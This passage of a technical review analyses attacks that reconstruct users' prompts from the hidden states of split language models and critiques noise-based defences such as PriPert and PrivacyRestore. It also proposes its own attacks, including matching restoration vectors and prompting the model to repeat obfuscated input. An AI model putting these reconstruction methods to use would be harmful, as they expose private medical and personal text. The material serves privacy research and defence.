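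Yao and Li instead adapted UnSplit, an attack on image classifiers. It alternates between improving a guess at the text and a guess at the client's weights, using gradient descent for both. The table shows the share of tokens the attack recovered when the client ran one transformer layer.

| Model | Before the first weight update | After one update |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.57% | 0.42% |
| OPT | 43.55% | 2.95% |
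| Llama 2 7B | 36.08% | 0.88% |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.82% | 0.12% |

Before the first update, the server has the client's exact weights, so a low score at that point most likely means the search was weak. Vocabulary matching with exact weights recovered every test prompt from the first layer of Llama 3.1.

The attack's collapse after one update has more to do with the training setting. Dropout, which is used during training, sets randomly chosen values to zero. When Yao and Li switched it off, the attack again recovered over 80% of the tokens from GPT-2 after an update, and over 50% from OPT. During inference, models normally run without dropout and their weights stay the same from one request to the next, so users of split inference have neither protection.

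Dropout may not be the full explanation, because it was also on before the first update, when the attack on GPT-2 worked. The change in the weights also seems too small to explain the collapse, since one step at Yao and Li's learning rate of 0.000005 moves each weight by roughly that amount. They also blame layer normalisation, saying that the server lacks the averages this layer builds up from the training data. But standard layer normalisation calculates its averages from each vector and stores none.

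Some of the results they count as failures still reveal a good deal. When the client fine-tuned only a small adapter, the attack on GPT-2 recovered 11.69% of the tokens after one update. Their sample reconstruction at that accuracy, from an article about a warship, includes the ship's name, "Caradoc", and the words "Oerlikon light AA guns".

The study therefore shows that one attack usually fails while a client is training its model with dropout. It provides little evidence about inference and none about what a trained decoder can recover.

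### How the test text changes the score

An interceptor who has the client weights can also train a decoder, making all the training pairs on their own computer without contacting the victim. Politis and Pappas (2026) used this kind of attacker in *LLM-Attack Suite*, a framework for comparing attacks on split models, to measure how much a score depends on the text.

The client ran the first six of the twelve layers in the smallest GPT-2. The attacker had the public version of those layers and fitted a linear map from hidden states to token embeddings. For each intercepted vector, the attacker applied the map and picked the token with the nearest embedding. Politis and Pappas ran this attack on three text collections and compared it with always guessing the most common token in the attacker's own text.

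| Text | Guessing baseline | Tokens recovered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic clinical notes | 6.25% | 100.00% | 93.75 points |
| Source code | 20.31% | 64.94% | 44.63 points |
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 2.64% | 63.25% | 60.61 points |

The attack improved on guessing much more for Wikipedia than for code, although the scores for the two look almost the same. One token makes up a fifth of the code text, so guessing works better there.

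The clinical notes that produced the perfect score came from templates that repeat the same phrases, so the attacker's examples were probably very close to the test text. Politis and Pappas warn that the result does not measure recovery from real medical records. A hospital that uses standard forms might still be at greater risk than one whose doctors write freely.

The linear map gives a first guess, which an interceptor who has the weights can improve by testing candidates. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) measures this for an attacker who sees only the hidden states. The attacker makes the training pairs from just 32 public passages of 32 tokens each. They use the map to list 32 candidates for each position, run these through the public client layers, and keep the two partial texts whose hidden states best match the intercepted ones.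 The paper's other attacker also uses gradients, which the server sends back only during training.

The victim had fine-tuned the model, so the public layers were not an exact copy. The attack still recovered 97.39% of the tokens after layer 3 and 94.20% after layer 6. It reproduced 43.13% of the 32-token passages without error after layer 3 and 13.71% after layer 6.

Scattered mistakes would produce a large gap like this between the two measures. If each token independently has a 94.2% chance of being right, all 32 will be right about 15% of the time. For a 100-token prompt, that falls to about 0.3%, although the attacker would still recover about 94 of the tokens. The share of perfect reconstructions is therefore a poor measure of privacy unless the prompts are very short. It also counts trivial errors as failures. In one passage, the attack replaced the first token, a quotation mark, with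 a version that has a space before it, which looks the same in print.

A low rate of exact reproduction can also make a defence look good. Politis and Pappas tested secret mixup, which blends each vector the client sends with a decoy from earlier data. The attacker reproduced at most 1.48% of the passages exactly, but still recovered 83–91% of the tokens and 48–66% of the names.

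## Adding noise to hidden states

A client can add random numbers to its hidden states before it sends them. The server then runs the remaining layers on slightly wrong vectors, and an interceptor has to recover the prompt from them. More noise makes the prompt harder to recover but also makes the server's answer worse. The defence is useful only if some amount of noise hides the prompt and still leaves a good answer.

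### What differential privacy guarantees

Researchers usually describe this protection in terms of differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn from a randomised output. In the local version, the user's own device adds the noise, so the user doesn't have to trust the recipient. A mechanism *M* satisfies *ε*-local differential privacy if, for any two inputs *x* and *x*′ and any set *S* of possible outputs,

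Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*]

The number *ε* limits how far the noised message can shift an interceptor's beliefs. Suppose an interceptor knows everything in the prompt about Anna Berg except the diagnosis, and thinks "HIV" and "flu" equally likely. If *ε* is 1, the noised message can raise the odds of either word to at most 2.7 to 1. The limit is 148 to 1 if *ε* is 5, and about 22,000 to 1 if *ε* is 10.

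This definition treats all pairs of inputs alike, so "HIV" must be as hard to tell from "banana" as from "flu". That takes so much noise that the server could hardly distinguish a medical question from a recipe. A weaker guarantee, dχ-privacy, takes the distance between the inputs into account. Li, Li and Yang (2026), in *HiddenEcho*, give it as

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(*η* dχ(*x*, *x*′)) × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*]

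where dχ(*x*, *x*′) is the distance between the two inputs, for example between their embeddings, and *η* sets the strength of the protection. Tokens with similar embeddings stay hard to tell apart, while very different ones may be easy to distinguish.

The usual way to do this is to add a random vector *z* whose probability density is proportional to exp(−*η*‖*z*‖). The noise that produces a given output from *x*′ differs in length from the noise that produces it from *x* by at most the distance between *x* and *x*′, so the density changes by at most the factor in the formula. In *d* dimensions, the noise has an average length of *d*/*η*. For Qwen2 1.5B, whose hidden states have 1,536 dimensions, that is about 15 if *η* is 100 and 0.26 if *η* is 6,000.

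The formal bound can guarantee almost nothing even when the noise works well. For two embeddings 0.5 apart, an *η* of 100 allows odds of exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹, to 1. Noise of length 15 would still make the two tokens hard to tell apart, because outputs that give odds that high almost never occur. Measured attack results are therefore often more informative than the value of *η*.

### How the budget adds up

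The total *ε*, often called the privacy budget, grows with the number of vectors. If the client adds independent noise to each vector, the probability of the whole message is the product of the vectors' probabilities, so the factors exp(*ε*) multiply and their exponents add. For two 25-token prompts that differ in every token, an *ε* of 1 per token becomes 25 in total, which allows odds of 72 billion to 1. With dχ-privacy, the exponent is *η* times the sum of the distances between corresponding tokens.

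The privacy budget also depends on where the client adds the noise. If the client adds it to the embeddings, replacing "HIV" with "flu" changes only one vector. After several layers, the same replacement also changes the hidden state of every later token, and all of those vectors count towards the budget.

Repeated queries add up in the same way. If the user sends one prompt ten times with fresh noise, the total is ten times as large. The interceptor can also average the ten versions, which reduces the noise to about a third. A client can prevent this by storing the noised vectors and sending the same ones again.

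### How much noise stops matching

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SipIt recovers the right token if the noise vector is shorter than *Δ*/2, where *Δ* is the smallest distance between two candidates' hidden states. Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* in each of *d* entries has a length of about *σ*√*d*. Even when this length is far greater than *Δ*/2, the right token's hidden state can still be the closest to the noisy one.

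An interceptor who picks the nearest candidate goes wrong only if the noise carries the vector more than halfway towards another one. Movement in that direction has a standard deviation of just *σ*, so for one wrong candidate at distance *Δ*, the probability of a mistake is

Q(*Δ*/2*σ*)

where Q is the upper tail of the standard normal distribution. The table works this out for a gap of 0.129 and a width of 4,096.

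| *σ* per entry | Length of the noise | Multiple of SipIt's margin | Chance that one close rival wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.064 | 1 | Practically zero |
| 0.02 | 1.28 | 20 | 0.06% |
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 50 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 99 | 26% |

These numbers are only illustrative. The gap of 0.129 is the smallest distance that Nikolaou and colleagues found between different prompts in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. But the candidates for a single position may be closer together or further apart.

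The interceptor also has to compare many candidates. If all 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary were 0.129 away from the right one, about 80 of them would appear to match better than the right one at a *σ* of 0.02. At twice that distance, each token's chance of doing so falls to about 6 in 100 billion, so only the closest candidates matter, and mismatches at later positions help rule those out.

Fan and colleagues tested SipIt and ActInv, their gradient attack on the whole prompt, on hidden states from Qwen3 8B with added noise. The noise had a variance of 0.1, so its *σ* was about 0.32 and each noise vector had a length of about 20. The average of precision and recall fell from 99.7% to 90.6% for both attacks. The prompts were very short, but the result shows that long noise vectors can still leave most tokens recoverable.

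### What plain noise does to the answer

The server has to process the same noised vectors as the attacker. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the server's answers from 0 to 4 and compared the grades with the precision of ActInv on the same general questions.

| Variance of the noise | Qwen3 0.6B, precision | Qwen3 0.6B, answer grade | Falcon3 1B, precision | Falcon3 1B, answer grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
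| 0.0001 | 99.8% | 3.16 | 96.4% | 2.47 |
| 0.01 | 99.4% | 3.07 | 95.8% | 2.15 |
| 0.1 | 94.5% | 2.64 | 95.6% | 1.98 |
| 1 | 3.6% | 0.54 | 78.7% | 0.53 |

Noise made Falcon3's answers almost worthless, yet nearly four-fifths of the tokens the attacker reconstructed were still correct. The strongest noise stopped the attack on Qwen3 but also made the model unusable. A variance between 0.1 and 1 might protect Qwen3 while keeping its answers usable, but nothing in that range was tested.

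Dong and colleagues reached a similar result with a trained decoder. They used their T5 translator to reconstruct mental health questions from hidden states in the middle of Llama 3 8B. To measure how much the defence degraded the model's answers, they ran the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. In the table, similarity measures how close the reconstruction is in meaning to the original, on a scale up to 100. It was 97 without a defence.

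| Defence | MMLU score | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | F1 of 88.8 |
| Model weights rounded to 4 bits | 62% | F1 of 88.6 |
| Dropout: 70% or more of the values set to zero | Close to guessing | Similarity still above 70 |
| Gaussian noise on the embeddings, *σ* = 0.01 | Below 40% | Almost unaffected |
| Gaussian noise on the embeddings, *σ* = 0.05 or 0.1 | Close to guessing | Blocked |
| Laplace noise on the hidden states, *ε* = 5,000 | Slightly lower | As effective as before |

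Laplace noise is the standard mechanism for *ε*-differential privacy. In the test shown here, the client limited every entry of the hidden state to the range from −200 to 200 before adding noise. The noise scale is normally the width of this range divided by *ε*, which gives 400/5,000 = 0.08. (The paper prints the fraction upside down.) For a single entry, an *ε* of 5,000 already allows an output to be exp(5,000) times as likely under one value as under another. For all 4,096 entries of one vector, the total *ε* is about 20 million, so the formal guarantee has no practical meaning.

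Token Basis Selection, the same group's gradient attack, recovered nothing meaningful even with the weakest Laplace noise they tried. The decoder could still recover text from those vectors, so the noise had disrupted the gradient search without removing the information about the words. A defence tested only against gradient attacks could therefore look much safer than it is.

### Removing the noise on the client

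The client has the original prompt and the noise it added, so it can try to correct the server's output. Split-and-Denoise (Mai and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea. According to *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (Gu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the client runs only the embedding layer, adds noise to each token's embedding and sends the result to the server. The server runs all the transformer layers and returns its output, which a denoising model on the client corrects. The noise gives each token dχ-privacy.

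The design suits classification better than text generation, but its classification results are also modest. Gu and colleagues (not the Gu, Ye and Liu who built PIDI) tested its noise and denoiser on BERT, using a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. They set the noise so that an attacker who picks the nearest embedding recovered 2% of the tokens. At that noise level, the model answered 71% of the questions correctly. About two-thirds of the pairs in the dataset have the same meaning, so always answering yes would score nearly as well.

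HiddenEcho, Li and colleagues' system, also sends noised embeddings and gives the same dχ-privacy guarantee. They found that errors from the noise grow as they pass through the server's layers, and that by the final output they are too large to correct there alone. The server therefore returns hidden states from several layers, and a small transformer on the client combines these with the clean embeddings, layer by layer, to produce the final result. To save bandwidth, the server shortens the vectors and returns hidden states only from the layers that affect the output most, which cut traffic by about 85% in classification tasks.

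The table gives results for Qwen2 1.5B. The attacker knew the embedding table and picked the nearest token. AUC measures how well a classifier separates the classes, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing and 1 being perfect.

| Task | *η* | Tokens recovered | AUC, noise only | AUC, Split-and-Denoise | AUC, HiddenEcho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning or not | 100 | 1.2% | 0.551 | 0.513 | 0.660 |
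| Same meaning or not | 6,000 | 13.3% | 0.599 | 0.533 | 0.668 |
| Tone of financial news | 100 | 1.2% | 0.596 | 0.558 | 0.857 |
| Tone of financial news | 6,000 | 11.4% | 0.617 | 0.630 | 0.866 |
| Topic of BBC news | 100 | 2.7% | 0.648 | 0.627 | 0.732 |
| Topic of BBC news | 6,000 | 18.0% | 0.803 | 0.637 | 0.951 |

All three methods expose the same share of tokens, because the server receives the same kind of noised embeddings in each case. HiddenEcho improves the result without changing how much this attacker can read.

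The server's contribution is less clear. On financial news, making the noise 60 times smaller raised HiddenEcho's AUC by only 0.009. The client's transformer receives the clean text, so it may account for most of the performance on that task. On BBC news, reducing the noise helped a great deal, which suggests that the server's model matters more there.

Gu and colleagues found a similar problem in InferDPT, a design for text generation. Its client randomly replaces words in the prompt, and a small local model then rewrites the server's answer using the original prompt. The amount of noise hardly affected the quality of the text, which was close to what the local model achieved alone, so the user gains little from sending anything to the server.

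Li and colleagues also trained a network to guess people's age and education from their noised tweets. A defence can hide most words and still reveal such facts, since many words in a text may hint at them. Their attack became more accurate as the noise got weaker.

### Training the server to tolerate noise

Gu and colleagues' own system, DEL, leaves the correction to the server, so that the client doesn't need a denoising model. A request takes three steps:

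1. The client looks up the token embeddings, and a small encoder shortens each one by a factor of 32. For Llama 3 8B, this turns 4,096 numbers into 128.
2. The client rounds each number at random to one of a few levels between −*A* and *A*, with probabilities that keep the average correct. If there are only two levels and *A* is 0.1, the value 0.05 becomes 0.1 three times out of four and −0.1 otherwise.
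3. The server expands the vectors to their original length and places a soft prompt in front of them. This is a series of 100 vectors that the server's owner has trained to help the model cope with the noise.

The random rounding both compresses the vectors and provides the privacy. It guarantees approximately *μ*-Gaussian differential privacy for each token. This means that telling two tokens apart is at least about as hard as deciding whether a number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean *μ*, both with standard deviation 1. If the two distributions are equally likely, the best guess is wrong with probability Q(*μ*/2), the same formula as for the nearest-candidate test.

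With a *μ* of 20, the strictest setting in one of the paper's comparisons, that probability is about 10⁻²³, so in the worst case the attacker can almost always tell two tokens apart. This bound assumes that every entry of the two vectors differs as much as possible. Real tokens are closer together, so tests are again needed to show how well the defence works.

The table shows how well Llama 3 8B continued Wikipedia articles. The score compares the meaning of the generated text with that of the real continuation. The model scored 0.773 without protection.

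| Tokens recovered by the attacker | Soft prompt trained on matching text | Soft prompt trained on general web text |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.562 | 0.514 |
| 10% | 0.720 | 0.642 |
| 20% | 0.783 | 0.756 |

At the 20% level, the protected model scored slightly higher than the unprotected one, probably because the soft prompt also adapted the model to Wikipedia text. At that level, about five tokens would be readable in a prompt as long as the one about Anna Berg.

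The soft prompt is essential. At a *μ* of 52, it reduced the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 2,739 to 17.

The tests used two attacks. The first picks the token whose embedding is most similar to the noised vector. The second masks each recovered token in turn and uses BERT to predict it from the surrounding tokens, which worked less well. Neither attack combines evidence from the noised vector with evidence from the context. An attacker who did so could resolve many ambiguous tokens, because a token that is only the third-nearest match may be the only one that makes sense in the sentence.

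DEL also leaves the answer unprotected, because the server generates it as readable text.

### Learning where to put the noise

Plain noise is equally strong in every direction, including directions that matter a lot to the model. Roberts, Mylonakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Obfuscations Of LLM Embedding Sequences*, train a transformer to choose the noise instead. Their method, the Stained Glass Transform, changes the embeddings *x* of a prompt to

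*x̃* = *x* + *m*(*x*) + *s*(*x*)*u*

where *m*(*x*) is a learned shift, *s*(*x*) sets the strength of the noise in each entry, and *u* is standard Gaussian noise. Both the shift and the strength depend on the whole prompt. The client sends *x̃*, and the server's model runs on it unchanged.

Training aims to keep the model's predictions close to those for the clean embeddings while minimizing the mutual information between *x̃* and *x*, which is how much seeing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

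Roberts and colleagues, who all work at Protopia AI, compared this with plain Gaussian noise on Llama 3.2 1B. Plain noise lowered benchmark results by 20 percentage points before it began to stop an attacker who picks the nearest token. The learned version lowered them by 2 points, and the same attacker failed on 93% of tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, with much longer training, the learned version lowered results by 0.4 points and the attacker failed on 98% of tokens.

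One of their experiments shows that testing against a single attack can be misleading. They trained a version of their method to push each embedding as far as possible from its original direction. The nearest-token attack then failed on 99.98% of tokens, but the correct token was usually among the furthest from the noised vector. An attacker who noticed this and chose from the furthest tokens failed on only 3%.

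They also tried BeamClean, an attack that estimates the noise and uses a language model to choose between candidates. On prompts that contain personal information, BeamClean failed on 87% of tokens, but by the paper's measure about 47% of the personal information was still recoverable. Names and numbers seem to survive the noise better than ordinary words, so the share of hidden tokens overstates the protection. (A version trained with a simpler objective left less than 2% of the personal information readable, but it gave no useful bound on mutual information.)

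The formal guarantee is weaker than it looks because it applies only to reconstructing a single entry of the vector. A theorem from earlier work limits an attacker's chance of success if the mutual information is small, and for Llama 3.2 1B the limit is 12.7%. Roberts and colleagues based this limit on the mutual information for single entries, which came to 1.11 nats per entry (a nat is about 1.44 bits). An attacker can combine all 2,048 entries in a vector, and identifying one of 128,000 tokens takes only about 12 nats.

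These attackers do not include a decoder trained on pairs of prompts and transformed vectors, though anyone with a copy of the transform could produce as many pairs as they like. A server operator might not need a decoder. The model can still answer questions about the altered embeddings, so the operator could add an instruction to repeat the text above and read the output.

### Choosing the direction of the noise

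In the matching calculation, random noise with a *σ* of 0.02 and a length of 1.28 rarely misleads the interceptor, but noise of length 0.065 is enough if it points straight at the nearest wrong candidate. The client could therefore hide a token with a much smaller change by choosing the noise's direction.

Fan and colleagues look for such directions by studying how errors grow when an attacker works backwards through a layer. Suppose a layer leaves the first number of a vector unchanged and divides the second by ten. If the client changes the first output by 0.1, the reconstructed input is off by 0.1, but the same change to the second output makes it off by 1.

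They propose a measure of this effect called the Perturbation Amplification Factor (PAF). Near a given input, a layer acts roughly like a matrix *J*, and its PAF is the average, over random output errors, of

Σᵢ ‖*J*‖ |cos *θ*ᵢ| / √(*λ*ᵢ + 1)

where *λ*ᵢ is the *i*th eigenvalue of *JJ*ᵀ and *θ*ᵢ is the angle between the error, after multiplication by the matrix, and the matching eigenvector. A high value is supposed to mean that a layer resists reconstruction. In Falcon3 1B, the values ranged from 0.116 to 5.281. Activation functions scored low in all four models tested, and Fan and colleagues conclude that these functions make a prompt easier to recover.

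In simple cases, the formula seems to give a low PAF when it should give a high one. A layer that multiplies a single number by 0.1 makes errors ten times larger when it is inverted, but its PAF is only about 0.1. The paper's own check suggests the same problem. Fan and colleagues expected that bypassing a high-PAF layer would help the attacker, which would produce a positive correlation between PAF and attack success, but they report negative correlations, between −0.59 and −0.81. The claim about activation functions is therefore doubtful.

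Their defence, PriPert, doesn't depend on these values. It looks for the change to the hidden states that would cause the largest reconstruction error within a fixed limit. A version that adds a short vector in the most damaging direction worked less well, so the main tests use one that sets selected entries to zero. The table compares this version with zeroing the smallest entries, using ActInv on general questions to Qwen3 30B. The grade, from 0 to 4, is the average of GPT-4o's scores for accuracy and completeness.

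| Entries set to zero | Smallest entries, precision | Smallest entries, answer grade | PriPert, precision | PriPert, answer grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.95% | 3.51 | 92.67% | 3.75 |
| 30% | 99.11% | 2.73 | 74.03% | 3.33 |
| 50% | 97.38% | 1.95 | 47.80% | 2.73 |
| 70% | 82.90% | 1.78 | 26.34% | 2.46 |
| 90% | 45.83% | 1.47 | 19.45% | 2.17 |

PriPert gave better privacy and better answers at every level. With half the entries set to zero on Qwen3 8B, Qu and colleagues' attack scored 46% against PriPert, compared with 96% when the client zeroed the smallest entries. PriPert takes about 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on a powerful graphics card, roughly four times as long as adding plain noise, and would be slower on a phone.

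The results are less reassuring for the published example, the question about why some people enjoy frightening things such as roller coasters. With half the entries set to zero, the reconstruction was mostly nonsense but still contained "enjoy the sensation" and "roller coast". The model's answer wrongly explained the question as "a classic metaphor for societal divides".

Fan and colleagues did not run an attack designed for PriPert. They argue that ActInv already adapts to it because cosine distance is insensitive to zero entries, but this is only partly true. If the real hidden state is (3, 4) and the client sends (3, 0), the correct guess has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to what was sent, while a wrong guess that produces (3, 0) scores 1. The search is therefore drawn towards prompts that reproduce the zeros.

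They also prove a lower limit on the reconstruction error, which they say holds for any attack strategy. But the proof assumes that the attacker looks for an input that reproduces the altered vector exactly, including its zeros, which an attacker who knows the defence has no reason to do.

Such an attacker could use vocabulary matching and compare only the nonzero entries. PriPert leaves those entries unchanged, so the right token would still match them almost exactly. With half of the 4,096 entries removed, each vector keeps 2,048 of its original values, far more than an interceptor needs to identify one token.

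## Finding and reading private spans

Adding noise to every token damages the answer, and most words in a prompt are harmless to reveal. In the question about Anna Berg, the user may want to hide only "HIV" and "dolutegravir", the drug that reveals the diagnosis. Each is a private span, a run of neighbouring tokens that the user wants to keep secret. Several defences change only the private spans and leave the rest readable.

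An interceptor can learn that a prompt has a private span, where the span is, and which words it contains. A defence can hide the words and still reveal the other two facts, which may be harmful on their own. For example, if a clinic's form has a line for infectious diseases that most patients leave empty, anyone who learns that Anna Berg filled it in knows something about her health.

### Where a span begins

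An interceptor who knows the form's wording but not the patient's entries can locate the first entry by running the blank form through the client layers and comparing the result with the intercepted vectors row by row. Each hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the hidden states before the first entry are the same for every patient. The entry begins at the first row that differs by more than rounding error.

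In the three-word model from the earlier examples, let the form be "no ___ no" and the patient's entry "pain".

| Row | Blank form | Intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1.5, 0) | (2.5, 2) |
| 3 | None | (1.75, 0.5) |

Row 2 is the first mismatch, so the entry starts there. The client sent three rows and the form has two words, so the entry is one word long. If the form has several blanks, the row count gives only their total length.

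If the entry starts with the form's own next word, the mismatch appears only after the entry has begun. After the first entry, every row differs from the corresponding row of the blank form because it depends on what the patient wrote. To find the second entry, the interceptor has to recover the first or use a trained decoder that still recognises the form's words in a changed context.

The interceptor may not need the weights. If they can submit text, they can send the blank form through the victim's client layers. Otherwise they can compare two patients' messages, because the rows match up to the point where the entries differ. If the form begins with the diagnosis, patients with the same diagnosis also share the rows for it. The interceptor can then group patients by diagnosis, and if one patient's diagnosis is public, they learn the diagnosis of everyone else in that group.

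Luo and colleagues saw this pattern in real models when they compared two sentences that differed only in "dog" and "cat". They did not test it on forms, so we can only infer from how attention works how reliably it would locate private spans.

### Noise on private tokens only

Without a defence, an interceptor who has the weights would read the whole prompt by vocabulary matching. The position of a private span matters more when the client makes the span's words unreadable, for example by adding noise only to the private tokens.

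Clients can get more accurate answers by protecting only the private spans of a prompt instead of every token. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PrivacyRestore*, tested a standard method for dχ-privacy, the variant of differential privacy that protects similar inputs more than different ones. The method adds noise to a token's embedding and replaces the token with the one whose embedding is nearest to the result. On medical questions with four possible answers, Llama 2 7B scored 28.8% when the client applied the method to every token and 44.7% when it applied the method only to the private spans, with the same total privacy budget.

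Selective noise can reveal where the private span is. If the client adds noise only to the private tokens' hidden states, just before sending them, the other tokens' hidden states stay exact. The interceptor finds a matching token for each hidden state until reaching the private span, where no token matches.

The rows after the span then reveal the word, because they depend on the clean private token. In "no pain no", suppose noise has made row 2 useless. Row 3 is still (1.75, 0.5), and an interceptor who knows that the form ends in "no" can calculate the row 3 that each vocabulary entry would produce: (1.5, 0) for "no", (1.25, 0.25) for "fever" and (1.75, 0.5) for "pain", which matches. For a one-token span in a real model, this takes at most one test per vocabulary entry. A longer span allows far more combinations, though the interceptor could use a language model to test the likely ones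 first.

Adding the noise to the embeddings before the client layers stops this leak, because the later rows then depend on the noisy embeddings. However, these embeddings don't correspond to any token in the vocabulary, so the first row of the span still has no match.

Replacing the private token with another real token, as in the method above, removes the numerical trace, so the interceptor recovers a text made of ordinary words. If that text reads "has parliament and takes 50 mg", the out-of-place word "parliament" still shows where the diagnosis was.

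A client that adds equally strong noise to every token avoids marking the private span, but loses the gain in answer quality that selective noise provides. Zeng and colleagues measured that gain, but not how often an attacker could locate the noised tokens. The claim that selective noise marks those tokens is again an inference, though a fairly safe one where the neighbouring rows have no noise added.

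### How PrivacyRestore works

Zeng and colleagues' own defence removes the private spans and sends a single noisy vector in their place. The server runs every layer of the model and receives the remaining text in readable form, so this isn't split inference. The client only needs to run BERT, which is small enough for an ordinary device.

The server's owner prepares the system in four steps:

1. List the types of private span that users are likely to have, such as "fever" or "black stools". The main medical test used 149 types.
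2. Choose which attention heads to adjust. (A head is one of the units that carry out attention side by side within a layer; Llama 2 7B has 1,024.) For each type and each head, train a small classifier to tell from the head's output at the last token whether the prompt contains that type. Rank the heads by accuracy for each type, then combine the rankings into one common set of *K* heads. *K* is 175 in the main test.
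3. Train a restoration vector for each type and each chosen head, leaving the model itself unchanged. Training pushes the model to answer the incomplete prompt as it would answer the full one, and to prefer that answer to the one it gives without the missing facts.
4. Release all the restoration vectors to the clients.

When a user writes a prompt, they mark the private spans themselves. A BERT-based classifier on the device assigns each span to a type, and the client removes the spans from the text. It then combines their restoration vectors:

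*Z* = Σₛ *w*ₛ*r*ₛ / ‖Σₛ *w*ₛ*r*ₛ‖

Here *r*ₛ joins the restoration vectors of span *s*'s type for all *K* heads into one long vector. The weight *w*ₛ is the average attention that the span receives in BERT, so a diagnosis should count for more than a passing remark. Dividing by the length of the sum gives *Z* a length of 1. The client adds noise and sends the result, called the meta vector, with the incomplete text:

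*R* = *Z* + *N*, where the density of *N* is proportional to exp(−*ε*‖*N*‖)

The server runs the model on the incomplete text and changes the output *u*ₕ of each chosen head *h* at the last token to

*u*ₕ + ‖*u*ₕ‖*R*ₕ

where *R*ₕ is the part of the meta vector for that head.

The client sends a single vector, whose size is the same however many spans it represents. If it sent one vector per span, anyone could count the spans. All spans use a common set of heads for a similar reason. If "HIV" used one set of heads and "flu" another, the choice of heads would reveal the diagnosis.

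The presence of a meta vector can still reveal that the user has hidden something if the client sends one only when it has removed text. The client could avoid this by sending a vector with every prompt.

### What it does to the answers

Zeng and colleagues built two medical test sets and one legal test set. The model chooses among four diagnoses in the medical sets and four judgments in the legal set. The table shows the share of correct choices at the same total privacy budget.

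| Method | Pri-DDXPlus (medical) | Pri-NLICE (medical) | Pri-SLJA (legal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on every token | 28.79% | 29.08% | 16.66% |
| Noise on private spans | 44.71% | 30.00% | 24.23% |
| Paraphrasing on the client | 27.92% | 28.46% | 16.21% |
| PrivacyRestore | 62.97% | 62.23% | 35.47% |

On Pri-DDXPlus, the model scored 64.88% with the full prompt and 33.57% when the client removed the spans and sent nothing in their place. PrivacyRestore regained about 94% of that loss. The legal result is much weaker, at about ten points above guessing.

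The benefit would probably be smaller for ordinary prompts. Zeng and colleagues kept only examples in which removing the private spans greatly changed the model's output, because in most of the others a user could leave the spans out and get much the same answer.

The result also depends on a long list of types. With only the 80 most common types, the score on Pri-DDXPlus fell to 45.83%, and with 100 it was 54.93%. A patient with a rare disease may therefore gain little. PrivacyRestore slowed the model from 41 to 26 tokens per second on this test set, and to a little under 80% of its normal speed on the other two.

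### The attacks in the paper

Zeng and colleagues trained two attack models on the meta vector. One used GPT-2 to write out the private spans, and the other predicted which tokens they contained. Both did worse against PrivacyRestore than against the other defences at the same privacy budget.

Two further attacks also use the remaining text. One turns the vector into text and gives that text and the incomplete prompt to a second GPT-2. The other runs GPT-2 on the incomplete prompt and steers it with the meta vector, to imitate the server. The table gives their ROUGE-L scores against the wording of the private spans. A higher *ε* means less noise, and the main results use *ε* = 75.

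| Attack | Test set | *ε* = 1 | *ε* = 75 | *ε* = 175 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded vector plus remaining text | Pri-DDXPlus | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Decoded vector plus remaining text | Pri-SLJA | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Steered GPT-2 | Pri-DDXPlus | 0.002 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| Steered GPT-2 | Pri-SLJA | 0.016 | 0.086 | 0.106 |

All of these scores are very low, but the attack that decodes the vector did no better when the noise was 175 times weaker. This suggests something other than the noise limited the attack, such as a poor choice of attack model. Running the same attack on a vector without noise would show whether it can decode the vector at all.

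ROUGE-L is also a poor measure of this kind of leak. GPT-4 had reworded the test prompts to make them more varied, so an attacker who correctly names the type "fever" gets no credit if the patient wrote "I've been burning up", even though the attacker has learned the patient's symptom.

The appendix also reports an attack on the model's hidden states after the server has added the meta vector, which is the most relevant test of the threat from someone who has broken into the server. The test used Llama 7B and states from the first, sixteenth and last layers, with *ε* at 0.01, 0.86 and 2.01. But its nine scores are identical to those of the steered GPT-2 on the three test sets with *ε* at 1, 20 and 40. One set of numbers must be a mistake, so the hidden-state result can't count as evidence of safety until someone repeats the test.

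### An attacker with the list of vectors

Zeng and colleagues conclude that attackers who obtain both the text and the meta vector "still cannot infer any user privacy". They note that the model's weights and the choice of heads are secret. But the server's operator knows both, and anyone who installs the client receives the restoration vectors.

This allows a simple attack that does not appear in the paper. The attacker measures how closely the meta vector points in the direction of each restoration vector and picks the best match. If the user removed several spans, the attacker looks for the weighted sum of restoration vectors that fits best. Without noise, this would be easy. If the vectors for HIV, fever and cough were (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the attacker could tell from a *Z* of (0.8, 0.6, 0) that the user has HIV and a fever but no cough. The attacker would also learn how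 many types of span the user had removed, so the single vector hides that number only if the noise is strong enough.

Each head in Llama 2 7B produces 128 numbers, so a meta vector for 175 heads has 22,400. With *ε* at 75, the noise would have an average length of 22,400/75, or about 299, compared with 1 for the signal. The server would add a vector about 23 times as long as the head's own output at each chosen head. That much noise should make the model produce nonsense, yet it scored within two points of its unprotected result.

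The rival method raises the same doubt. To give it an equal privacy budget, Zeng and colleagues set *ε* to 1.86 for each private token on Pri-DDXPlus. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, the noise would have a length of about 2,200, while no two embeddings were more than 1.64 apart. This noise should have replaced each private token with a more or less random word. But the model scored 11 points higher with these replacements than with the private spans removed.

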